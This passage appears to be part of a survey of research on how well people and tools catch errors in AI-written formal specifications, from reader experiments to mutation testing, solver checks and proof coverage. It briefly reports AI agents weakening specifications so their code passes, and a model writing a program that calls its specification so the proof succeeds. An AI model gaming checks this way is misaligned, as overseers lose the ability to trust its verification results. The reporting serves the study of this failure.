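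The Z group averaged 8.3 marks out of 22 and the Java group 8.8, so both missed more than half of the marks. The small gap is a good result for Z, since the students probably had more practice at reading code. But with 18 people in each group, the Z readers' true average could have been up to 25% lower, so the result doesn't show that Z and Java are equally easy to read.

After the experiment, Snook found three mistakes in the Z text. Two were trivial, but the third used one of the definitions in a way that Z does not allow, and the right correction was not obvious. None of the students had mentioned these mistakes. Snook assumes that the students worked out what the text was meant to say. Nobody had asked them to look for mistakes, but a reader who automatically fills in the intended meaning is unlikely to find many.

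Readers also have trouble with what a specification leaves open. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students got 89% of the questions about symbols right and 79% of those about "if ... then" statements, but only 63% of those about operations whose specification did not cover every situation. Version 2 of the transfer has a similar gap when account A holds less than 30.

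Some notations give familiar words unfamiliar meanings. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that a specification can describe what happens over time. Suppose a bank says that an account stays frozen until its owner proves their identity. In English, this can be true even if the owner never does so and the account stays frozen for ever. In linear temporal logic, a widely used version, "frozen until identified" also requires that the owner is eventually identified.

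Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that half of a class of 57 students missed this promise when they translated formulas into English, as did nine of 11 students in a later group. Students also often forgot the word "always". Without it, "if a payment leaves, a receipt follows" applies only to the first moment, so a program could satisfy it without sending a receipt for any later payment.

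People were better at reading these formulas than at writing them. Students got 23% to 24% of their translations from logic into English wrong, and 47% of their translations from English into logic. Researchers who already knew the notation got 15% and 28% wrong. This supports having AI write specifications and people read them, but a reader who misunderstands "until" won't notice when an AI uses it wrongly.

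### A wrong postcondition to try

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge whether postconditions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 were right. Each programmer saw up to ten short functions, each with a postcondition and a description of what the function should do, and had to assume that the code was right.

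One function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, in order and without repeats. Given 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, it returns 2, 3. Here is one of its postconditions in words:

1. Go through the first list and keep each element that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result.
2. Sort the elements you kept.
3. They must now be identical to the result.

It is worth deciding whether this is right before reading on.

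The postcondition is wrong. Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, so the function correctly returns 1. We keep both 1s from the first list because 1 is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result. We drop the 2 because it isn't in the second list. That leaves 1, 1, which doesn't match the result, so the postcondition rejects a correct answer. It doesn't remove repeats from the first list, although "exactly once" looks like a ban on them.

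Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function approved it. This was the biggest gap among the 26 functions. On average, about 14 people judged each postcondition, so the figures for a single function are rough.

Across all the functions, programmers approved 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the wrong ones. They would have approved 50% of each by tossing a coin, so reading helped a little. If half of all postconditions are correct, one programmer's approval raises the chance that a particular one is correct from 50% to 59%.

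The programmers' average confidence was about 4 out of 5, whether their answers were right or wrong. Those with more experience of programming, Python or writing assertions did no better. The programmers took an average of 123 seconds to spot a wrong postcondition and 97 seconds to approve one by mistake.

### Too strict and too weak

Kaufman and Murali counted a postcondition as wrong if it rejects at least one correct result. The 49% therefore refers to postconditions that are too strict, and a failed proof could expose many of these without anyone reading them. However, an AI agent might respond to the failed proof by changing the code. To satisfy the postcondition above, the function would have to leave out every shared element that the first list repeats, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it would return no elements.

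A postcondition that is too weak doesn't make a proof fail, so catching it depends more on readers. The "correct" postcondition for the same function requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted with no repeats. An empty list always satisfies this, even when the two lists share elements, and it also satisfies the very similar GPT-4 specification that Lahiri criticises. The 92% who approved the "correct" postcondition had answered the question correctly, since every correct result satisfies it.

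Kaufman and Murali also asked participants how completely each postcondition described the function. For the correct postconditions, they compared the answers with the number of planted faults each could detect. The rank correlation was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, but a correlation this low means the understanding is slight.

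Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other people to think aloud while judging five functions each. Comparing the postcondition with the description one requirement at a time worked well. One wrong postcondition omitted the requirement that three numbers all be integers, and 75% of the programmers in the main experiment had caught it. This method can catch an omission only if the description includes the missing requirement. People also tried to think of inputs that would break a postcondition, but usually only once they suspected it was wrong. Of the 11 wrong answers in these sessions, seven involved a feeling that the postcondition was right or wrong.

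### A tendency to approve

Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) found 25 papers on temporal logic that made this kind of claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors. They therefore recruited 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, to judge rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which can set time limits, such as requiring a robot to reach a square within 20 steps.

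A set of rules was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win the game. Suppose the rules required a robot to avoid its opponents and reach the flag within 20 steps. The robot could obey them and still lose, because it also has to bring the flag home to win. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could obey them, or that some plan could obey them and lose. They earned extra money for each correct answer.

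Participants were right 45% of the time. Choosing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. This result is more worrying than Kaufman and Murali's 49%, because rules that allow a loss are too weak, and a robot that follows them shows no problem until it loses. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

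The participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also describe older experiments by Vinter, in which computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to things in the real world. In a bank's specification, for example, someone who reads the word "owner" may assume that only the owner can move the money, even if no rule requires it.

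Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to make people search harder. Their 55 participants judged rules for a similar game as either valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to support each answer by drawing routes that obeyed the rules, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". In one of these groups, software told people whether their routes obeyed the rules.

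| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Hurley and colleagues excluded people who gave up, leaving about 15 in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points. The overall score of 65% is less of an improvement on the earlier experiment's 45% than it appears, because people chose between two answers instead of three, and would get 50% by guessing rather than 33%.

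Drawing routes may even have misled some participants. When the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. Three winning routes don't show that every route wins, although they may be reassuring. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for a way to get it caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose jobs involve looking for such cases. If they did better, that would strengthen the argument for leaving specifications to auditors.

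Readers do not always tend to approve. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, people were about as accurate on invalid rules as on valid ones. For one of Kaufman and Murali's functions, 82% of programmers caught the wrong postcondition and only 18% recognised the correct one. But the tendency was strong in two of the three experiments that looked for mistakes, and Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalysed Greenman's data. A producer who relies on readers should expect them to approve too often.

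### Explanations in English

De Moura and Kleppmann both expect AI to help by explaining specifications in plain language. Kaufman and Murali expected comments to help too, and registered that prediction before their experiment. Some programmers saw a postcondition with no comment, and others saw one with a comment that was exact, too strict, too weak or wrong. GPT-3.5 wrote many of the comments, and the researchers checked which kind each one was.

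Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones made no significant difference. Programmers spent about 20 seconds longer on a postcondition with an exact comment than on one without a comment, so they seem to have read it.

Comments that left something out were worse than exact ones. For the shared-elements function, one such comment said that the result was sorted and that its elements were in both lists, but did not mention repeats. With incomplete comments, programmers were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment, yet their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The rise in confidence is fairly clear. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the drop was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments, and only just (p = 0.037).

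If the effect is real, it is a problem for any method that simplifies specifications, including Hickey's Salt method, because a reader may mistake a simplified restatement for the whole specification.

Siu and colleagues showed participants some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. Even in English, participants had to think of every plan that the rules allowed.

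Neither experiment fairly tests what current AI can do. A person can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, and a current model would probably write fewer incomplete explanations than GPT-3.5 did. But the exact comments were already as accurate as an explanation can be, so better accuracy alone won't solve the problem.

### Comparing specifications and judging examples

Readers may do better when they can compare several specifications for the same code. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 graduate students who had taken courses on the notation to rate specifications for 14 C functions. Each function had five specifications, four written by AI tools and one by people, and the students did not know which was which. They scored each specification from 1 to 5 for how well it captured what the function was meant to do.

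AutoSpec, a tool that often produces trivial specifications, scored 1.6. SpecSyn, the researchers' own tool, scored 4.1, and the human-written specifications scored 4.0. Trained readers can apparently recognise a specification that says almost nothing. It is less clear that they can recognise one with a few gaps. In a separate test on whole programs, SpecSyn's specifications covered on average about 76% of what the human-written ones required. Its specifications for these 14 functions may not have had such gaps, or the students may have overlooked them. Ma and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone found a mistake.

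Another option is to show people examples instead of formulas, as TiCoder does. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested it on 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). (Lahiri calls them all professional developers, but nine came from universities.) In each of three tasks, the programmers had to find the correct program, if there was one, among several written by an AI.

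- Programmers who saw five programs and no examples were right 40% of the time.
- Those who first judged two examples, by saying whether the output shown was correct, were right 84% of the time.
- Those who had to supply the output themselves were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%.

Programmers who judged examples also found the work less demanding. The improvement to 84% came partly from examples being easier to judge, and partly from TiCoder using the answers to remove one or two faulty programs, which left fewer to choose from. The researchers had also picked examples that would expose some of the faults, and in real use nobody knows in advance which examples will do that.

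People's responses to the examples are more informative. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had suggested it. But in another task TiCoder did suggest wrong outputs, and everyone who saw them rejected them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only about five people saw each set of examples.

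An example could have exposed the wrong postcondition for shared elements. A tool could ask whether 1 is a correct result for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Most programmers would say yes, and the tool could then report that the postcondition rejects it. To expose the weakness in the other version, the tool could ask whether an empty result would be correct. Answering these questions is much easier than judging the formulas, but a person or a tool has to come up with them.

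### What nobody has tested

The experiments differ in who took part, what participants had to do, and what they could use to check their answers.

| Experiment | Readers | Notation | Task | What readers could check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snook | Students | Z or Java | Explain the text | Nothing |
| Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer | Students trained in Z | Z | Work out what it means | Sample data |
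| Greenman and colleagues | Students and researchers | Temporal logic | Translate to and from English | Nothing |
| Kaufman and Murali | Programmers | Python | Catch a mistake | A description and correct code |
| Siu and colleagues | Mostly the general public | Temporal logic | Catch a mistake | The rules of the game |
| Hurley and colleagues | Mostly the general public | Temporal logic | Catch a mistake | The rules of the game |
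| Ma and colleagues | Students trained in the notation | A specification language for C | Give a rating | The code |
| Fakhoury and colleagues | Programmers | Examples | Choose the correct program | A description |

In these experiments, everyone who had to catch a mistake knew exactly what the program or robot was supposed to do. Real readers often don't, and have to rely on what they know about the field. None of the experiments tested people on software from their own field.

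These studies also did not test ordinary users on real products. Siu and Hurley included people with no technical training, but used a simple game. Nobody has tested whether bank customers notice when something important is missing from a specification of their bank's app, with or without an AI to explain it.

The specifications were also short. Kaufman and Murali used single postconditions for textbook functions, and the longest rules in Hurley and colleagues' experiment had 97 symbols. All were much shorter than the definitions behind the xv6 theorem. On the other hand, participants spent only a few minutes on each question and had little to lose, while an auditor would have days and would be answerable for the result. Newer models also make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, but nobody knows whether the remaining mistakes are easier or harder to see.

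Several readers might do better than one. If each independently caught 49% of wrong postconditions, five readers together would catch about 97%. But 78% of the correct ones would also draw an objection from at least one reader, so someone would have to settle many disputes. Readers are also not independent, because they tend to miss the same mistakes. If each had a 10% chance of catching a mistake, as with the shared-elements function, five readers together would catch it only 41% of the time. Nobody has tested groups of readers who can discuss what they find.

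For the original proposal to work, readers need only catch more mistakes in a specification than they would by reading the code for the same length of time. The most important gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments compared how well people found mistakes in the two. Snook compared only how well people understood a specification and a program. Researchers could test this by giving one group a banking program that lets customers spend each other's money and another group a specification that allows the same thing.

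## Whether tools can find the errors that readers miss

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment approved half of the wrong postconditions they read, so it would help if tools could do some of the checking. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, points out that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches what the user wants. But a tool can look for signs that a specification is faulty, such as a useless program that satisfies it.

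### Planting faults in the code

*Mutation testing* plants small faults in a program and checks whether the specification rejects each faulty version. Suppose a program should move 30 from account A, which holds 100, to account B, which holds 50. A third account, C, is empty. A tool tries three faulty versions of this program.

| Faulty program | Final balances (A, B, C) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2, and no other account changes |
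|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100, 50, 0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Moves 29 instead of 30 | 71, 79, 0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Moves 30, and also credits C with 30 | 70, 80, 30 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Version 2 misses the third program because it has no rule about C. The tool can't identify the missing rule, but it can show someone a program in which C gains 30 from nowhere, which makes the rule easy to guess.

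*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automated this for Dafny, the language that PC3 uses. The tool makes one change at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. It produced 118,458 altered versions of 794 programs. On average, the verifier rejected 82% of a program's altered versions, but this probably overstates how many errors the specifications catch. Dafny programs also contain hints that help the verifier reason about loops, and a change that invalidates a hint can make the proof fail even if the result satisfies the postcondition.

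Someone then has to look at the versions that pass, because many are harmless. If the transfer adds 30 to B before taking it from A, the balances come out the same, and any specification should allow it. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 versions that passed, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original, 50 were unclear, and 77 exposed real weaknesses in five specifications. One of the five programs was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, but its specification allowed an empty list. Lahiri had found the same omission in GPT-4's specification for that task.

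Language models had written four of those five programs. The researchers who published the four had inspected them by hand and reported only one of the weaknesses. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the tool can find weaknesses that careful readers miss.

Mutation testing can reveal a rule missing from the specification only if the code obeys that rule. Suppose the bank's program checks that the customer owns account A, but the specification doesn't require this. When the tool deletes the check, the proof still succeeds, which reveals the omission. If the programmer forgot the check too, the tool has nothing to delete. Most of the tool's changes replace or remove existing code, so it would be unlikely to produce the program that credits C. A language model that writes the faulty versions might produce it, and Amaral and colleagues mention earlier work that used one.

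### Specifications that exclude nothing, or everything

Some mistakes are detectable before any code exists. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, describes a set of checks in which a solver searches the specification for them. On the transfer, four of the searches would work like this:

- **Can the rule ever apply?** If a precondition requires A to hold less than 30, a rule that begins "if A holds at least 30" never applies.
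- **Does the rule exclude anything?** "A falls by 30 or it doesn't" is true of every program.
- **Does some input have no acceptable result?** In version 2, this happens if a customer enters the same account twice.
- **Does some input have several acceptable results?** In version 2, this happens if A holds less than 30.

Sometimes the error is in the request itself. Shashank asked three Claude models to write a checkout function for a shop where shipping is free from $50 and adding an item must never lower the total. These rules conflict because a $49.99 order costs $54.98 with shipping, and adding a one-cent item would lower the total to $50.00. The solver found the conflict in 65 seconds or less.

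The models also detected it, but each worked around it differently and continued. One charged $4.98 for shipping on a $50 order, another cut shipping to 2 cents just below $50, and the third let the total fall. Each model also wrote between 134 and 745 tests, which its program passed.

For short requests, a solver may add little. Shashank also tried the checks on published programming problems whose descriptions had been made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The checks could process 53 of the altered descriptions, and for 34 of those they led to a question backed by a solver's result. When the same model was told to ask questions before coding, without tools, it asked at least one question for about 56 of 60.

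A specification can pass all four searches and still be wrong. Suppose it requires A to fall and B to rise by 29, which is the wrong amount, but covers every other case properly. It is still consistent and precise.

Researchers can also miss a vacuous specification by testing only its postcondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct result in a test set and rejected every incorrect one. But its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle, so the specification guaranteed nothing about those inputs. Testing the precondition separately, on inputs it must allow, catches this error.

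### Translating the specification back into English

None of these searches looks at the original request. A tool called claimcheck does. Its developers built it for a Claude Code hackathon, according to *New open tool*, and Socket's *claimcheck* describes how it works with Dafny:

1. A person or an AI agent states that a certain theorem covers a certain requirement.
2. One model translates the theorem into English without seeing the requirement.
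3. A different model compares the translation with the requirement and flags any mismatch.

Hiding the requirement in step 2 matters because a model that has been shown it may read it into the theorem, as Snook's students seem to have done with the faulty Z text. Without the requirement, a model would translate version 1 as something like "A and B have the same total as before, and neither is negative", which is clearly different from a request to move 30 from A to B.

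A match is less informative than a mismatch. Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*, which documents a related tool, gives the example of a function that "clamps" a number into a range. If the range is 1 to 5, 7 should become 5 and 3 should stay 3. The formal postcondition requires only that the result lie within the range, so a function that always returns 1 satisfies it. The English description stresses that the result never falls outside the range, and an accurate translation of the postcondition would match it on that point. To spot the omission, the comparing model has to infer that "clamps" implies more than that.

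*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* uses a formal tool for the comparison instead. A model translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, and the tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one translation went wrong, but the first translation can be wrong even if they are equivalent. Version 1, for example, would go into English and come back as version 1, even though the customer had asked for something else. The researchers tried the method on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

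Clover, an earlier system from the time of GPT-4, compares a program, the comment that describes it, and its specification. Stanford AI Lab's *Clover* lists six checks. In one, Dafny verifies the code against the specification. In the other five, GPT-4 sees only one of the three items and recreates another from it, and Clover compares the result with the original. For instance, GPT-4 writes new code from the specification alone, and Clover tests whether the new code behaves like the original. A model that saw only version 1 would have no reason to move exactly 30.

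Clover's developers tested it on 60 textbook programs, each with one correct version and three incorrect ones. It rejected every incorrect version. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct ones when it ran each check once, and 52 when it ran each check ten times. This is a good record for small programs, but Clover detects only inconsistencies between the comment, the code and the specification, so it cannot detect a misunderstanding that all three share.

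### Asking for a second specification

Another way to catch a misreading is to have two models translate the same request separately and see whether they agree. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tried this on the numerical entry criteria of clinical trials. One model turned the criteria into a specification. Another wrote a program from the same text without seeing its thresholds in the specification, and Dafny checked whether the program matched the specification.

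When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs, the two results matched for 59.3% of the documents that Maji could evaluate. The instructions caused some of the disagreement, because one job called for following the wording literally and the other for working out what the doctors meant. Newer models matched less often, with GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini agreeing for only 34.4%.

In Maji's first design, both models received the same ready-made list of facts, and 50 of 52 programs passed at once. They agreed so often because the list left them nothing to disagree about. In one later case, the model wrote a program that called the specification itself, and Dafny accepted that too. A successful proof therefore can't show that two models reached the same answer independently.

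When two agents formalise the same requirements, their disagreements are more useful than their agreements for finding errors. Shashank had two Claude agents separately formalise the requirements for four hardware designs. The agents disagreed 45 times, and every disagreement revealed a real error. When they agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice.

The drawback is that a person has to settle the disagreements. Shashank compared several rules for accepting a requirement automatically. Among the rules that never certified a violated requirement, the most permissive accepted only 31 of 104 formal requirements on the reference designs, and the rest needed review.

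### Official test data and real services

A specification can also be compared with something that neither the user nor the AI wrote. For a public standard, this may be an established program that follows the same standard or a *test vector*, which is an official input with its expected output.

Philipp relied on both test data and other programs in *The Prover Is the Judge*, a study in which agents used SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The faulty FrodoKEM encoder passed every proof and the official tests for the smallest version of the scheme, and only the tests for the larger versions exposed it. The SSH program with two values in the wrong order completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH because that stage uses only one of the two, so the fault showed only in the first encrypted message. Test data and other programs catch only the faults they happen to exercise,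 so it is worth testing widely with both.

The few parts of the collection that the agents proved to compute the right answer include the hash functions, AES (a standard encryption method) and some code that reads messages. Philipp used separate tools to test whether running times depended on secret data.

Outside evidence loses its value if it comes from the same source as the code. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) audited the payment system of Dubray's own restaurant. Claude models had written the code, and the audit ran it against an emulator that imitates the payment company's service.

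If the restaurant's system sends the same payment request twice, the company returns an error that identifies the original payment. The code looked for the payment's number in the field where the emulator put it, but the real service puts it somewhere else. A sequence of recovery steps therefore worked in every test but could never run in practice. Dubray discovered this with a single request to the company's own test service.

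### How good AI-written specifications are now

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification that people wrote in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write their own specifications from the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 produced an arguably valid one for 91.3% of the problems in its first run and 97.5% in a second run with more guidance. Across all its runs, it did so at least once for 98.8%.

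The benchmark's own scoring gives a much lower figure. It requires a proof that the AI's specification is equivalent to the reference, and Claude produced one for only 67 of the 161 problems (41.6%), mainly because the references were often wrong. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of them, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. For another 13 problems, the reference and Claude's specification were both reasonable readings of an ambiguous description.

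Nair and colleagues print one of the faulty references, for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. In words, it requires:

If a = 0, then the result is 0 and, if a is not 0, twice the result divided by a equals h.

The first "if" applies to everything after it, so the rule has no effect unless a is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, a program could return 999 instead of 3 without breaking the rule.

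Another of their examples, for adding x and y, is even easier to misread. The reference requires that there be some number r such that, if the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0. Every program satisfies this specification, though Nair and colleagues treat it as another way of requiring the program to return x + y. Suppose the program returns 999 for 2 + 3, and let r be 0. The program doesn't return 0, so the "if" part is false and the whole statement is true. A search for rules that exclude nothing would have caught this error.

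Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty references. Claude proved its programs correct against 34 of the others. Equivalence proofs can also mislead, because CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one. Claude passed the test twice in this way.

The 98.8% also needs some caution because Claude itself judged whether its specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its reasoning. CLEVER's authors confirmed the faults in the references, but not that Claude's specifications were right. Even so, Claude must have made a great many unnoticed mistakes if it did as badly as the people who wrote the references.

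Nair and colleagues tried to measure quality more broadly, using GPT-5.6 Sol on CLEVER and 189 other problems. They ran four set-ups on the 189 problems and recorded 185 passes and 469 failures in 756 attempts. However, 357 of the failures involved errors in the testing software, and the other 112 lacked enough evidence to establish a real mistake. The results therefore neither support nor contradict the high figure for Claude, and mostly show how hard it is to measure whether a specification is right.

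Results on larger or more difficult systems vary widely:

| Study | What the AI had to specify | Models | How the researchers judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shashank | Requirements of four hardware designs, from English | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Comparison with a tested reference | 45% correct |
| Dubray | The restaurant's payment process, from about 3,000 lines of code | Four Claude models | 101 recorded steps of the running code | 96% to 100% of steps correct, in the simplest format |

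Shashank's requirements contained deliberate contradictions and ambiguities, which helps explain the low score. The AI's specifications were all well formed, but many had the wrong timing or conditions. Anyone relying on them would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as satisfied.

Dubray's models had an easier task in one respect, because they only had to describe what existing code did. A perfect score shows that the specification matches the code, including its mistakes. The audit found seven gaps in how that code handled failures. In one, if a staff member cancels a payment just as the system is creating it, the till shows "cancelled" but the customer can still be charged. Dubray found most of the gaps by checking a separate model of the system against rules about what should happen, such as the rule that no charge may be lost.

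### When one model does everything

An AI system can write the code, the specification and the tests, and then review them all. Suppose it misreads one request in ten. If an independent reviewer makes the same mistake one time in ten, the error goes unnoticed in only one request in a hundred. If the reviewer always shares the misreading, the error goes unnoticed in one request in ten, and the review increases confidence in the software without catching any of these errors.

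In Shashank's experiments on code, each of ten tasks contained a conflict between two rules, like the one about shipping. Three Claude models wrote programs and tests for all ten. The programs violated 33 requirements in total. These violations are weak evidence about the models' ability, since the requests were contradictory, but the models' own tests caught none of them.

Using several models did not help much either. In nine of the ten tasks, all three models resolved the conflict the same way, and in eight of those their programs behaved identically on every input tried. A person comparing the programs for those eight tasks would have found no disagreement and might have concluded that the request was clear.

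AI reviewers can share these assumptions too. In another experiment, Shashank asked for a launch email with a greeting, three features, a benefit for each feature, and a body of fewer than seven sentences. If the greeting counts as part of the body, the required parts add up to seven sentences, so no email can meet the request. Claude Opus reviewed three emails against a checklist and marked all 33 items as passed. It had assumed that the greeting didn't count, which is reasonable, but it never mentioned the other reading.

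Checking with models from different companies may offer more protection. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 examined the CLEVER problems separately from Claude. Claude's audit had found a faulty reference or supporting definition in 81 entries, and at least one of the other two models identified the reference as faulty in 77 of them. CLEVER's developers then accepted the findings as well. Philipp suggests going further by having independent agents write both programs and tests from the same standard, an old technique that used to be too expensive. This would also show how often the agents make the same mistakes.

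Agents also sometimes weaken a specification so that their code passes, which is a good reason to freeze the specification before they start, as Philipp's verification farm does. Freezing doesn't help if the specification already contains the shared mistake.

One of Shashank's tasks produced such a mistake even with separate specification writers. A gift card may hold at most $500, and loading $100 or more earns a $5 bonus. The request was to refuse any load that would take the card over the limit. Read literally, this allows a load of $495.01 on an empty card, and the bonus then takes the balance to $500.01. Both specification writers and all three programs counted the bonus towards the limit and refused the load. Most shops may well want this, but Shashank had fixed the literal meaning in advance, so the checks certified three programs that violated it.

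Shashank then added another specification writer with instructions to choose a reading that the others had not. This created the missing disagreement, and the three false certificates disappeared. The first version also held back 12 of 87 correct certificates across the ten tasks, and a later version held back three. Shashank designed the method after seeing the failure, so it still needs a test on new requests. It also works only if something has marked the phrase as ambiguous. But it turns the hidden assumption about whether the bonus counts towards the limit into a question that a shop owner can answer without reading any logic.

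## Whether the proof covers the software that people run

Even a correct specification protects a customer only if the proof applies to the program on the customer's phone. A proof about source code covers only the text that a programmer or an AI agent wrote. How that code runs on the phone also depends on a compiler, other people's libraries, an operating system and a processor, and someone has to prove or assume that each behaves as expected.

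### From the source code outwards

The table follows the program that moves 30 from account A to account B.

| Layer | What people can prove | What they usually assume | How the transfer can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The instructions, as written, meet the specification | The compiler reads the language the same way as the proof tool | The two disagree about what happens when a balance gets too large |
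| Compiled program | The machine code does what the source code requires | The compiler has no bugs | The compiler turns "take 30" into something else |
| Operating system | The kernel matches a formal description of it | Saving a file or requesting memory works as documented | The system reports that it saved the new balance, but it didn't |
| Processor | The chip's design follows its instruction set | The manufactured chip follows the system model | A hardware fault changes a digit |
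| Surroundings | Very little | The network delivers each request once | The request arrives twice and A loses 60 |

A proof and a compiler may rely on different rules for the same programming language, and the mismatch is easy to overlook. Suppose a C program stores B's balance as a signed 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The programmer guards against overflow with the test "if B + 30 is less than B, refuse the transfer". The C standard doesn't define what happens when a signed number overflows, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the test, since B + 30 would then never be less than B. On most processors, a number that gets too large wraps round to a negative one, and the test would work if the compiler kept it. A proof based on wrap-around arithmetic would be valid, but it would describe a different program from the one that runs.

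Compilers can also mistranslate code. Regehr (2026) discusses tests in which a C compiler written by Claude mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Established compilers are far more reliable, but a proof about source code would provide little assurance about the compiled program if the producer used this compiler.

One remedy is to prove the compiler correct, as the developers of CompCert did. Another is to extend the proof to the machine code, as seL4's developers did in 2021 for RISC-V, an open processor design. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) explains that this proof removes the risk of a buggy or compromised compiler and the risk that the compiler and the kernel's developers interpret C differently.

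Below the machine code, the proof depends on the system model. The xv6 proof uses the official processor model from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, and adds devices, interrupts and power cuts. But a chip may not follow the standard. In 2024, researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, found that some instructions on the T-Head C910, a RISC-V chip, write directly to physical memory and bypass the protection that keeps programs apart. Any program on that chip could have overwritten a verified program's data. A proof based on the official model could not reveal this flaw, because the model does not include those instructions.

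### No crashes in 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem applied machine-code proofs to software already in wide use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the usual defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that constantly fuzzes open-source software. Its users supply small test programs, or entry points, each of which takes a string of bytes and passes it to some part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications:

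1. They took an existing test, compiled together with its library into a single RISC-V program.
2. They stated that for every input under 64 MB, this program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a check that developers put in their own code, such as "the balance is not negative here".)
3. Claude wrote a proof of that statement.
4. The kernel of the Rocq system checked the proof against the statement.

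Fuzzing covers only a small fraction of possible inputs, even when they are just a few bytes long. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte strings, so 105 million fuzzing runs, the number lean-zip received, could cover only about 2% of them.

This was a clever way to get specifications, since people had already decided which parts of each library to test and nobody had to define an image decoder or an XML reader. But the specifications are so weak that a library could satisfy most of them by ignoring its input and stopping. There are also only about two entry points per library, and code they don't reach has no proof.

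Claude proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The original seL4 proof had 200,000 lines. Nobody could read 180 million lines, so trust in the result depends entirely on the checker, the statements proved and the system model.

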